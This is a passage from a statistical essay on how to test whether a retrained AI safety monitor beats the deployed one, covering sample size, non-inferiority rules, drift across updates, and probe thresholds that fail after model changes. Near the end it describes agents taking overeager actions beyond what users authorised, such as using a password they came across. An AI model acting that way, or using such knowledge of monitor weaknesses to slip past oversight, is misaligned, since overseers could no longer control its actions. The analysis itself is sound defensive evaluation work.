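With only 100 harmful cases, the power is about 25%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a comparison of language classifiers that has the same power with 500 test cases and would need 2,000 to reach nearly 80%. The paper advises researchers to distrust even significant results from such a small test, because they can exaggerate the gain. With the running example's 15 discordant cases, only a split of 12 to 3 or wider is significant, so any candidate that passed would appear to catch at least nine more harmful actions per hundred, although the true gain is five.

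The required sample depends on how often the monitors disagree as well as on the size of the gain. If the candidate caught everything the incumbent caught plus five more per hundred, 155 harmful cases would be enough. If it caught fifteen more but missed ten that the incumbent caught, the net gain would be the same, but the company would need 783 cases. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time as roughly 2.8 × √(d / n), where d is the share of the n cases on which the monitors disagree. For the 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic used for its Claude Code monitor, assuming disagreement on 15% of them, that difference is 15 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a ten-point difference.

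Owners rarely know in advance how often the two monitors will disagree. Schepers and colleagues propose checking this rate partway through the test. The analyst counts the discordant cases without looking at which monitor they favour, then calculates how many more cases to collect. The test remains valid because the count doesn't show which monitor is ahead. In their simulations, power stayed between 83% and 86%, against a target of 80%. An owner who instead keeps checking the results and stops as soon as one monitor is significantly ahead will find false differences far too often.

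Evaluators can also save effort by dropping cases on which the monitors are unlikely to disagree. Kübler and colleagues ran one language model ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Removing these questions cut the benchmark almost in half but kept about 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the model and two compressed versions of it. A monitor's owner could do the same with harmful actions that every version catches easily. But the reduced set would no longer give the error rates needed to calculate expected cost, and it would hide a fault that made the candidate miss the easy cases.

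False alarms are much quicker to compare. The candidate alone flags 3,000 harmless actions a day, and the incumbent alone flags 1,000. The same formula gives a sample of about 7,850 harmless actions, about 31 of them discordant, which is roughly eleven minutes of the company's traffic. Similarly, *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, finds that a three-to-one split becomes detectable at about 30 discordant pairs. On average, the company's sample would contain fewer than one harmful action.

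The owner therefore needs about 600 times as many randomly sampled actions to get good evidence of the candidate's extra catches as to get good evidence of its extra alarms. Labelling only the cases on which the monitors disagree would reduce the work, but the owner would still have to wait for harmful cases to occur.

### Small counts and clean sheets

A false-negative rate estimated from a small number of harmful cases is imprecise. If the incumbent misses 20 of 100 harmful cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its false-negative rate runs from 12.7% to 29.2%. If the candidate misses 15 of 100, its interval runs from 8.7% to 23.5%. The 17% false-negative rate that Anthropic reported corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, with an interval from 8% to 30%.

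A monitor that misses none of n harmful cases can still have a false-negative rate above zero, but its owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That value is close to 3/n for all but very small samples.

| Harmful cases, none missed | 95% upper limit on the false-negative rate | Random actions needed at 1 in 10,000 |
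|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% | 520,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 30 million |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to public sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, so observing no harmful answers on it puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate.

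The rule also applies to lost catches. If the candidate catches all 80 harmful actions that the incumbent caught, it may still lose up to 3.7% of the incumbent's catches in future. If neither monitor misses anything in 300 cases, no cases are discordant and the test cannot rank the monitors.

These limits depend on conditions that collections of attacks often fail to meet. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) lists them for a classifier that detects AI-written text. The owner must fix the number of cases beforehand, keep them out of the training data and draw them independently. Texts that share an author or come from the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose 300 attacks are rewordings of ten originals, and a monitor either catches every version of an original or misses them all. The sample is then only as informative as ten cases, so if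 the monitor catches all 300, the upper limit on its false-negative rate is 26% instead of 1%.

### Negative flips

A candidate can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that the deployed monitor got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) counted these errors, called negative flips, when classifiers built on the language model BERT were replaced with newer or larger models. On one task, a larger version of BERT was 0.35 percentage points more accurate but produced negative flips on 2.8% of cases. Even retraining the same model with a different random seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases across four tasks.

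Some flips occur without any retraining. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged language model a second time with the same command, its score changed on 1.3% of questions. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, because rounding differences can alter an answer. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to judging a new version by its number of flips. One compressed model's score changed on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy, while another's changed on 9.0% and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

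For a monitor, the kind of flip matters more than the total. In the example, 3,000 of the 3,005 negative flips a day are false alarms. The other five are lost catches, which make up about 6% of the incumbent's catches. A team that relied on one of those five may reasonably mind losing it, even though the candidate catches more overall. Xie and colleagues reduced negative flips by about a third by training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. A monitor's developer could try this, but a candidate that copies the incumbent too closely may also copy its misses.

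### Three rules for accepting a candidate

McNemar's test asks whether there is any difference. An owner deciding on a replacement may care more about whether the candidate is worse by an amount that matters. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules for that decision. Let D be the candidate's estimated score minus the incumbent's, σ the standard error of that estimate, and m the largest loss the owner will tolerate, fixed before the test. At the 5% level, the owner accepts the candidate if

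- D ≥ −m (the point estimate is good enough);
- D + 1.645σ ≥ −m (the test has not detected harm);
- D − 1.645σ ≥ −m (the test has shown non-inferiority).

The second rule (no harm detected) and the third (non-inferiority) differ only by a sign, but when the owner collects less data, σ grows, which makes the second easier to pass and the third harder. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the candidate is truly 0.20 worse, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The no-harm-detected rule accepts this candidate 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

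In the running example, D is the difference in the share of harmful actions caught. The estimated gain is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8, so the non-inferiority rule's lower limit is a loss of roughly 1.3 points, or 1.5 by a more accurate method for small counts. The 100 cases are therefore enough to show that the candidate isn't more than 2 points worse, though not enough to show that it is better. A company that had chosen a margin of 2 points could accept the candidate, but one that had chosen a margin of 1 point could not.

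Zhang and colleagues then simulated testing candidates on several slices, which are subsets of cases defined beforehand, such as by type of harm or language. With 32 slices of 512 cases each, they made the candidate better than the incumbent on 31 and slightly worse than acceptable on the other. The candidate was released in about 41% of trials under the point-estimate rule, 99.7% under the no-harm-detected rule and 2.6% under the non-inferiority rule.

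The candidate's loss on the bad slice was 0.022, only 0.002 more than the margin of 0.020, and no rule could have detected that excess reliably with 512 cases. Averaged over all slices, the candidate was 0.077 better than the incumbent, so releasing it was a mistake only if the limit on each slice was absolute. Some owners would set an absolute limit on some slices, such as help with biological weapons, but few would set one on all 32.

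### Many slices and many candidates

Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because one will probably pass by luck. This correction is unnecessary when a candidate must pass on every slice. A candidate that is unacceptable on one slice can be released only if it passes the test on that slice, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The tests on the other slices can only lower its chance of release.

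Testing more slices also gives a good candidate more chances to fail. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the candidate was slightly better than the incumbent on every slice, again with 512 cases per slice. The rule released it 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice, the rule released it almost every time. The company in the example has 100 harmful actions a day, so ten types of harm would average ten cases each per day. *Qistas* sets a sensible minimum of 25 pairs per slice. It reports any smaller slice as an insufficient sample, with an interval but no test.

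Searching among candidates requires a correction for multiple testing. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the margin allowed, and tested them all on the same slice definition with 2,048 observations per candidate. When they released any candidate that passed at the 5% level, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent, but retrained versions of one monitor tend to make similar errors, so the uncorrected rate would probably be lower for them.

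A developer can avoid the correction for testing several candidates by choosing one candidate on development data and testing only that one on fresh cases. Google's practice of training 100 versions of a probe and keeping the best is harmless if the final test uses cases that played no part in the choice. If the candidate fails and its developers repair it, they need new cases for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the design.

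Even with a 5% limit, more than 5% of released candidates can be harmful. Suppose 90% of candidates were like the harmful one in the 32-slice simulation and 10% were like the safe one. The rule would release 2.6% of the harmful candidates and 24% of the safe ones, so about half of all released candidates would be harmful. To judge how many released candidates are real improvements, an owner needs to know how often retraining produces them.

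### A separate margin for each error rate

The false-negative and false-positive rates need separate margins. In the example, a margin of 2 percentage points on the false-negative rate allows two more misses a day. The same margin on the false-positive rate would allow about 20,000 more false alarms a day, four times as many as the incumbent raises.

The relative harm of the two errors gives a starting point for setting the margins. If one miss is as bad as 400 false alarms, two extra misses are as bad as 800 extra alarms, which corresponds to a margin of 0.08 points on the false-positive rate. The candidate would fail this test because it raises the rate by 0.2 points. It would also fail if a miss were as bad as 900 false alarms, although its extra catches would then be well worth the extra alarms. Tight margins on both errors prevent an owner from accepting any large trade between misses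 and false alarms, even a beneficial one.

Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests more flexibly. According to *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, guidelines recommend testing both the share of patients a test detects and the share of healthy people it correctly clears against separate preset minimums, and a new test must meet both. Stark and colleagues extend this to comparisons between two tests, allowing researchers to require superiority on one measure and only non-inferiority on the other.

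The company could require the candidate to catch more harm and to raise the false-positive rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 alarms a day. Testing the first requirement with 80% power would take 469 harmful cases, and testing the second with the same power would take about 25,000 harmless ones. Requiring both tests to succeed lowers the overall chance of success, so Stark and colleagues' example gives each test 90% power to achieve about 80% together.

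### Whether the candidate should bear the burden of proof

The non-inferiority rule keeps the incumbent whenever the evidence is insufficient. If harmful cases are rare, that could be nearly always.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and allowed a loss of 3 percentage points on any slice. The rule kept the incumbent in all ten runs. In five of them, the proposed replacements averaged 95.4% or 95.7% accuracy, depending on how the researchers built them, against 94.8% for the incumbent. With only about 36 test cases per digit, a replacement had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points to pass, which was impossible because the incumbent was already more than 90% accurate.

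The paper calculates that it would take about 6,658 cases per digit to bring the uncertainty below 3 points. This figure overstates the problem because it comes from a general bound that ignores how rarely two similar networks disagree. If the networks disagreed on 5% of cases and were equally accurate, a test based on discordant cases would have 80% power with about 340 cases per digit. That is still more than nine times as many as were available.

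By the same calculation, with a margin of 2 points on misses, the company needs about 190 harmful cases to accept a candidate that really catches five more per hundred than the incumbent. If the candidate is only as good as the incumbent, the company needs about 2,300 cases, which is every harmful action in 23 days. Applying the margin separately to ten equally common types of harm would extend that to 230 days. The objection is therefore strong against tests with many slices or small expected gains, and weaker against a single test of a clearly better candidate.

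Zhang and colleagues rightly answer that low power is no reason to adopt the no-harm-detected rule, because a candidate passes that rule most easily when the owner has the least evidence. They recommend collecting more informative data, setting a defensible margin, finding a better candidate or keeping the incumbent. But an owner could also do without a default and choose whichever monitor has the lower expected cost given the evidence so far.

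Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The candidate's 2,000 extra alarms a day are well established, so it must prevent more than two misses a day to be worthwhile. The harmful cases on which the monitors disagreed split 10 to 5 in the candidate's favour. If the owner began by treating every possible split as equally likely, and the rate of disagreement is held at 15%, the owner would now expect the candidate to prevent about 4.4 misses a day. Switching would then bring an average net benefit equivalent to avoiding 2,400 false alarms a day, with about a 76% chance of being better than keeping the incumbent. The p-value of 0.30 doesn't change this calculation. Keeping the incumbent also has an expected harm, and an owner who insists on being 95% sure before switching is treating a mistaken switch as 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal to switch.

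The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the owner has no prior view. Suppose the company's past updates had gained about as many catches as they lost, and the owner gave this history the weight of 40 discordant cases split evenly. After the same 10-to-5 result, the owner would expect the candidate to prevent only about 1.4 misses a day. The incumbent would then have the lower expected cost, even though the test data and cost ratio had not changed. The team that built the candidate and wants to release it often chooses the prior. Someone also has to choose a margin, but one fixed in advance is harder to manipulate.

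Small permitted losses can also add up. If a monitor is replaced every month and each test allows a margin of 2 points, performance could fall by 24 points in a year without a failed test. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed reference version or limiting the total loss across all releases.

Kübler and colleagues reverse the burden of proof and test whether a new version has become worse. This suits their problem because the new versions are cheaper to run, some of the changes should in theory have no effect, and a test set of about 20,000 questions can reveal an accuracy loss of 0.3 points. With that much data, where the burden falls makes little difference. A retrained monitor tested on a hundred harmful cases lacks these advantages, so for the few harms where any substantial loss would be unacceptable, the owner should require evidence that the candidate is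 non-inferior. For other harms, expected cost is a better guide than a default that the owner may never collect enough data to overturn, provided the prior reflects how past updates turned out.

Keeping the incumbent is safe only if it still works as well as it did. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the incumbent passes automatically because it is compared with itself, even though its performance may have declined since the company deployed it. An old set of labelled cases would not reveal this decline. If new attacks had raised the incumbent's false-negative rate to 40% while the candidate still missed 15%, about 42 recent harmful cases would give a test 80% power to detect the difference. This assumes that the incumbent caught 5% of cases that the candidate missed, and the candidate caught 30% that the incumbent missed.

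## Experiments on many model updates

To measure what share of accepted candidates are real improvements, researchers need more than one comparison. They can make hundreds of updates, use a limited sample to decide whether to accept each one, and then check every decision on data they had set aside.

### Choosing and testing on separate data

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, made 9,880 decisions about whether to replace a model with an updated one, using 76 real datasets and 1,400 synthetic tasks. An update is a false improvement if it looked better than the old model on the data used to choose it but scores no better on held-out data. Ties count as false improvements because replacing a model takes resources even when nothing improves.

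Each decision started with a standard classifier that flags a case when its estimated probability reaches 50%. On two-class tasks it had 173 alternatives, which moved the threshold or averaged the classifier's scores with those of one or two others. The alternative that scores best on a sample has usually been lucky, so its score there overstates how good it is. The simplest rule, which Sunaryono calls naive, does not correct for this and accepts the best alternative whenever it beats the standard classifier on the sample used to select it.

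BRIDGE is a stricter rule. In the usual set-up, it has 630 labelled cases for training the classifiers and another 1,800 for the decision.

1. Split the 1,800 cases into three folds of 600.
2. Choose the best alternative on two folds, then run it and the old classifier on the third. Repeat until each fold has served as the test once. The three rounds may choose three different alternatives.
3. Pool the test results and draw 20,000 new samples from them with replacement (a bootstrap). Calculate the gain over the old classifier in each sample.
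4. Accept the update if the fifth percentile of those gains is above a margin of 0.005, or half a percentage point. Otherwise keep the old classifier.
5. After an acceptance, choose the best alternative again using all 1,800 cases, and deploy that one.

The condition in step 4 resembles the non-inferiority rule, except that the candidate must be better by a margin, rather than not much worse. The fifth percentile isn't a true confidence limit, because the alternative deployed in step 5 may differ from those tested in step 2. The gate's error rate can be measured only on the held-out data.

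| Data | Decisions | False improvements among updates accepted by the naive rule | Among updates accepted by BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 1,100 | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 1,400 | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 2,400 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 3,700 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from OpenML, a public repository | 1,280 | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Small gains were the least trustworthy. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above two points. An owner who sees a candidate ahead by a few tenths of a point therefore has little reason to think it is better, at least if the candidate is the best of many.

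Most of the benefit comes from allowing for chance. On the 11 new datasets, Sunaryono reduced the naive rule's false-improvement rate from 19.1% to 10.8% by testing on separate folds alone. The margin alone reduced it to 10.2%, and the bootstrap limit alone to 7.0%. The bootstrap limit and the margin together reduced it to 2.7%. Adding separate folds lowered it to 1.1%, but this further difference was not statistically significant. Separate folds matter more when there are more alternatives to choose from. With 11,249 alternatives on the two-class OpenML datasets, the rate was 9.2% without separate folds and 3.4% with them.

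McNemar's test alone did not prevent false improvements from being accepted. When Sunaryono applied it to the same cases used to select the update, 12.0% of accepted updates on the new datasets and 34.8% on the synthetic tasks were false improvements. The test assumes that both models were fixed before anyone looked at the data. It also compares accuracy, whereas most of these experiments used weighted F1, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, averaged over the classes.

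### The real improvements that the gate rejects

BRIDGE rejects many good updates. It accepted between 34% and 80% of the updates that the naive rule accepted and that truly gained more than half a point. On the 11 new datasets, BRIDGE accepted 3 false improvements, compared with 203 for the naive rule, but it also rejected about 380 updates with real gains of more than half a point.

The average update that BRIDGE accepted on these datasets gained 2.5 times as much as the naive rule's average update, but BRIDGE accepted only 284 updates against 1,064, so its total gain was about two-thirds of the naive rule's. An owner who cared only about average performance, and could replace a model for free, would have done better by accepting every apparent improvement. BRIDGE is worthwhile if replacement is expensive or if a false improvement is especially harmful. On the new datasets, BRIDGE breaks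 even when each replacement costs the equivalent of a little under half of the naive rule's average gain per update.

Simpler precautions performed nearly as well as BRIDGE. Reserving part of the 1,800 cases for a single final test gave false-improvement rates of 1.3% or 3.2% on the new datasets, depending on how much was reserved, but it accepted fewer updates than BRIDGE because it had less data for the test. A corrected t-test, with the update chosen afresh in each split of the data, had a false-improvement rate of 2.3%. Per 100 decisions, it found 29.8 updates that gained more than half a point, compared with 24.9 for BRIDGE, so an owner could reasonably prefer it.

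*BRIDGE* is a preprint by a single author. Sunaryono stored a cryptographic fingerprint of each written plan before running the experiment, but did not file the plans with an outside registry, so readers have to trust the recorded times. The 0% clinical result is weaker than it looks. It came from a second run, after an earlier one with a different measure had failed the paper's own criterion, and the reduction is not significant when the six sources of clinical data are treated as the units of analysis. The clinical measure also counted one true positive as worth four false positives, which makes the best threshold about 20%, but the old classifier used 50%. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting the threshold, and comparing the classifiers at matched thresholds would remove that part. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

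How often apparent improvements are false depends heavily on the starting point. When Sunaryono judged the same clinical tasks by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases), only 0.3% of the naive rule's updates were false improvements. The starting threshold of 50% was so poor by that measure that almost any change helped. A monitor that its developers have tuned for years leaves less room for easy gains, so its owner should expect a higher rate of false improvements.

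### Rare harm

Sunaryono also removed cases of the rarer class from five large datasets until it made up 20%, 10% and finally 5% of cases. The paper's criterion was a 95% upper limit below 10% on the false-improvement rate. BRIDGE still met it with balanced accuracy but not with weighted F1, because weighted F1 gives a rare class very little weight.

At a prevalence of 5%, the 1,800 cases include 90 rare ones. At the invented company's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,800 actions would probably contain no harmful actions. The company could add harmful cases from elsewhere, but it would need many. Its candidate catches five more harmful actions per hundred than the incumbent and raises the false-positive rate by 0.2 points, so its balanced accuracy is 2.4 points higher. With 100 harmful cases, the fifth percentile of the estimated gain would typically be a loss of about 0.8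 points, so BRIDGE would reject the candidate. The company would need about 280 harmful cases for an even chance of acceptance.

Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so at this prevalence one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. An owner who weighs these errors differently should base the gate on expected cost instead.

None of Sunaryono's experiments involved language models or activation probes, and the updates were new thresholds and mixtures rather than models retrained on new data. The rates of 12.5% to 25.6% are therefore a reason to be wary of the naive rule, but not an estimate for monitors. An owner can get a better estimate by rescoring the company's past updates on cases collected after each decision.

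### Losses that add up over a series

Each of Sunaryono's decisions started over from an unimproved classifier. But a monitor's owner makes decisions in sequence, and each accepted candidate becomes the incumbent that the next one has to match.

In drug trials, medical statisticians call the build-up of small permitted losses bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same effect in software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update approved products under rules agreed beforehand. They call an update acceptable if it is better than its predecessor on at least one measure and not worse by more than a permitted margin on any other.

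Suppose the invented company accepts any update that catches up to two fewer of every 100 harmful actions, or raises up to 500 more false alarms a day, as long as it improves the other figure. In odd months, the new version catches two fewer harmful actions per 100 and raises 200 fewer false alarms a day. In even months, it catches one more per 100 and raises 500 more false alarms a day.

| Month | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms a day |
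|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 78 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 79 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 77 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 78 | 5,600 |
| 12 | 74 | 6,800 |

Every update satisfies the rule, but after a year the monitor catches six fewer harmful actions and raises 1,800 more false alarms. Each test result is correct, because each new version was acceptable compared with the one before.

A fixed cost ratio would have prevented this, because no single ratio justifies both trades. The odd-month trade lowers the expected cost only if a miss is worth less than 100 false alarms, and the even-month trade only if a miss is worth more than 500. Even when the owner judges by expected cost, the monitor can still get worse if the owner allows a small loss at each update or accepts a worse candidate after a lucky test.

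Feng and colleagues simulated the same pattern with a margin of 5 percentage points on two measures, sensitivity (the share of positive cases caught) and specificity (the share of negative cases cleared). Each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one and gained 1.25 on the other. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened for ten rounds and improved for ten. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model. Specificity was almost identical.

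| Approval policy | Models that slowly deteriorate | Models that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate only with the last approved model lost more than 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original model prevented that loss but did worse in the second simulation, because once the models were much better than the original, a candidate could lose most of that progress and still pass. Requiring a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far avoids both failures. In the company example, comparison with the original would have stopped the decline in the second month, when the proposed version was worse than the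 original on both counts.

### Error budgets and fresh test data

Repeated testing also gives bad candidates more chances to pass. If the company tests an unacceptable candidate every month, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the company will approve 0.6 bad candidates a year on average. An error budget limits the total across all the tests. If the company allows 0.05 bad approvals a year and divides that equally among the monthly tests, each test can have at most about a 0.42% chance of passing a bad candidate. Each test then needs about twice as many harmful cases to keep the same power.

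Feng and colleagues set their budget over a moving window, allowing an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the window has moved past that test. Without a window, the budget would shrink towards zero and the policy would stop approving good updates. In a variant of the policy, the budget for later tests increases when a model proves better than the previous best.

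Budgets slow down good updates too. When every proposed model in a simulation was 4 points better than the last approved one, all the policies that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 80%, but some got there sooner. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 79.0% when the policy approved everything, 77.1% when it compared each model with the last approved one, and 75.3% with the budget. A budget is therefore useful when a developer's updates are often bad, but only delays improvement when they nearly always help. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their budgeted policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

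These calculations assume new test data each time. Harmful cases are scarce, so an owner will be tempted to reuse a test set even after its results have influenced the design. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of them from the FDA, looked for ways to make such reuse safer.

The simplest remedy is to use fresh data for each test. When that is impossible, the tester can tell the developer only whether each candidate passed. Over 12 updates, a developer who reacts to these results could still arrive at any of 4,095 different tests. Dividing a 5% limit equally among them leaves 0.0012% for each, which hardly any candidate could pass. The 2022 paper's method makes passing easier by transferring a test's share of the limit to later tests after an approval. A developer who is confident that every update will pass can put the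 whole 5% on the first test and pass it along each time, but a single failure then ends the series. The method also applies a smaller correction when successive versions are similar, as retrained monitors usually are.

All of these guarantees assume that the cases stay the same over time. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the models changed from period to period, and bad updates looked good at particular moments. The budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model, left alone, would have had 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for cases that change. It runs a range of approval rules from cautious to permissive, gives more weight to those that have done well recently, and can decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. For a monitor,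 declining could mean sending the case to a human. The method keeps the average loss near or below that fixed amount, provided the cases change gradually and somebody labels a representative sample in every period. Neither assumption suits a monitor very well, since a new jailbreak can spread in a day and random samples contain hardly any harm.

### When the guarded model changes

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens to an activation probe when the underlying language model changes but the probe and its threshold stay the same. They used 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests. In each test, they trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag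 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold to the new model.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after Mistral's developer turned a raw text-predicting model into one that follows instructions. The probe's AUROC in that cell fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and it changed by no more than that in any other cell.

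An update can change a monitor's error rates at a fixed threshold without changing its AUROC. In an invented example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow the same curve with mean 1.96. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 36% of the harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the harmful ones. AUROC stays at 0.917 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

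The real probe behaved very similarly. The share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the update had in effect lowered the threshold. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that trade would be worthwhile only if a miss were as bad as about 3,600 false alarms. Real updates also change how spread out the scores are. Shire and Kim examined 63 combinations of update and model layer from nine of the updates. The shift in the average harmless score accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of the combinations. Including the change in spread raised this to 90.5%.

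The opposite change is more dangerous. When Mistral's instruction-following model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUROC fell by only 0.0043. False alarms also dropped to about a twentieth of what they had been. Reviewers would notice the drop in alarms and might well take it as an improvement. Only one of the 18 cells failed this way, which is too few to estimate how common the failure is.

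The updates fell into two groups with different results. In the first, which mostly turned raw models into instruction-following ones, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells. In the second, which mostly covered new releases and further training of models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. An owner of a deployed system is more likely to face the second kind of update. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

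### Detecting and correcting the shift

An owner who checks a probe's AUROC after each update would miss nearly all of this. Shire and Kim compared several checks on the first group of updates, with probes at many layers of each model, which gave 156 combinations. They call a combination damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check after an update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
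|---|---|---|
| AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate has doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false-positive rate has doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Scores of harmless prompts have changed in any way (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The second check needs no new labels. The owner runs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the updated model, then uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate, from a bell curve, the share now above the threshold. Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well. The comparison somewhat favors the rate checks over AUROC, because Shire and Kim define damage by the same quantity that those checks estimate. An AUROC check would still be useful if an update destroyed a probe's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones,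 but this did not happen in any of the 18 cells.

The owner can correct the threshold by scoring the same stored prompts with the updated model and picking the threshold that 1% of them reach. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single correction is less exact. With 1,000 stored prompts, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score, so the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The stored prompts need to resemble the traffic that the monitor reads, and the owner needs to protect them from tampering, since anyone who can alter them can influence the threshold.

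Correcting the threshold does not always restore the old miss rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the corrected probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. In the remaining cells of that group, it caught about as many as before or more. The owner cannot tell which has happened from harmless prompts alone and needs labelled harmful ones.

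Shire and Kim assume that the owner leaves the probe alone, but OpenAI, for one, does not. The finding still matters when an owner compares a retrained probe with the old one after a model update. If the old probe's false-positive rate has jumped to 15%, almost any candidate will look much better, but much of its lead may disappear once the owner corrects the old probe's threshold. The owner should make that correction first, because scoring 1,000 stored prompts takes far less work than training and testing a new monitor.

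## Tests on collected and staged harmful cases

Random samples contain few harmful cases, so most owners measure misses on cases they have collected from past incidents or staged for testing. They can still measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The false-negative rate then depends on which harms the owner puts in the test set. Suppose the incumbent misses 10% of blatant harmful actions and 60% of ambiguous ones, while the candidate misses 15% and 40%. If 10% of the test cases are ambiguous, the incumbent misses 15% overall and the candidate 17.5%. If half are ambiguous, the incumbent misses 35% and the candidate 27.5%. The ranking reverses once ambiguous cases exceed 20% of the set. Neither collecting more cases in the same proportions nor testing both monitors on the same cases would fix this. An owner who knew how common each kind of harm was in live traffic could weight the results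 to match, but hardly anyone knows this for rare harms.

### Three test sets for one monitor

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier, its monitor for Claude Code, on three sets of actions. The error rates given earlier come from the two sets of real actions.

| Test set | Cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
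| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a password it came across. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

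The 17% miss rate has a wide interval, from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% cannot be a simple count of misses among the 52 actions, because 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it does not explain how it got the figure, so readers cannot work out which actions each stage missed. The gap between the stages is about five actions. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what information the monitor should receive, so the published miss rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be on new cases.

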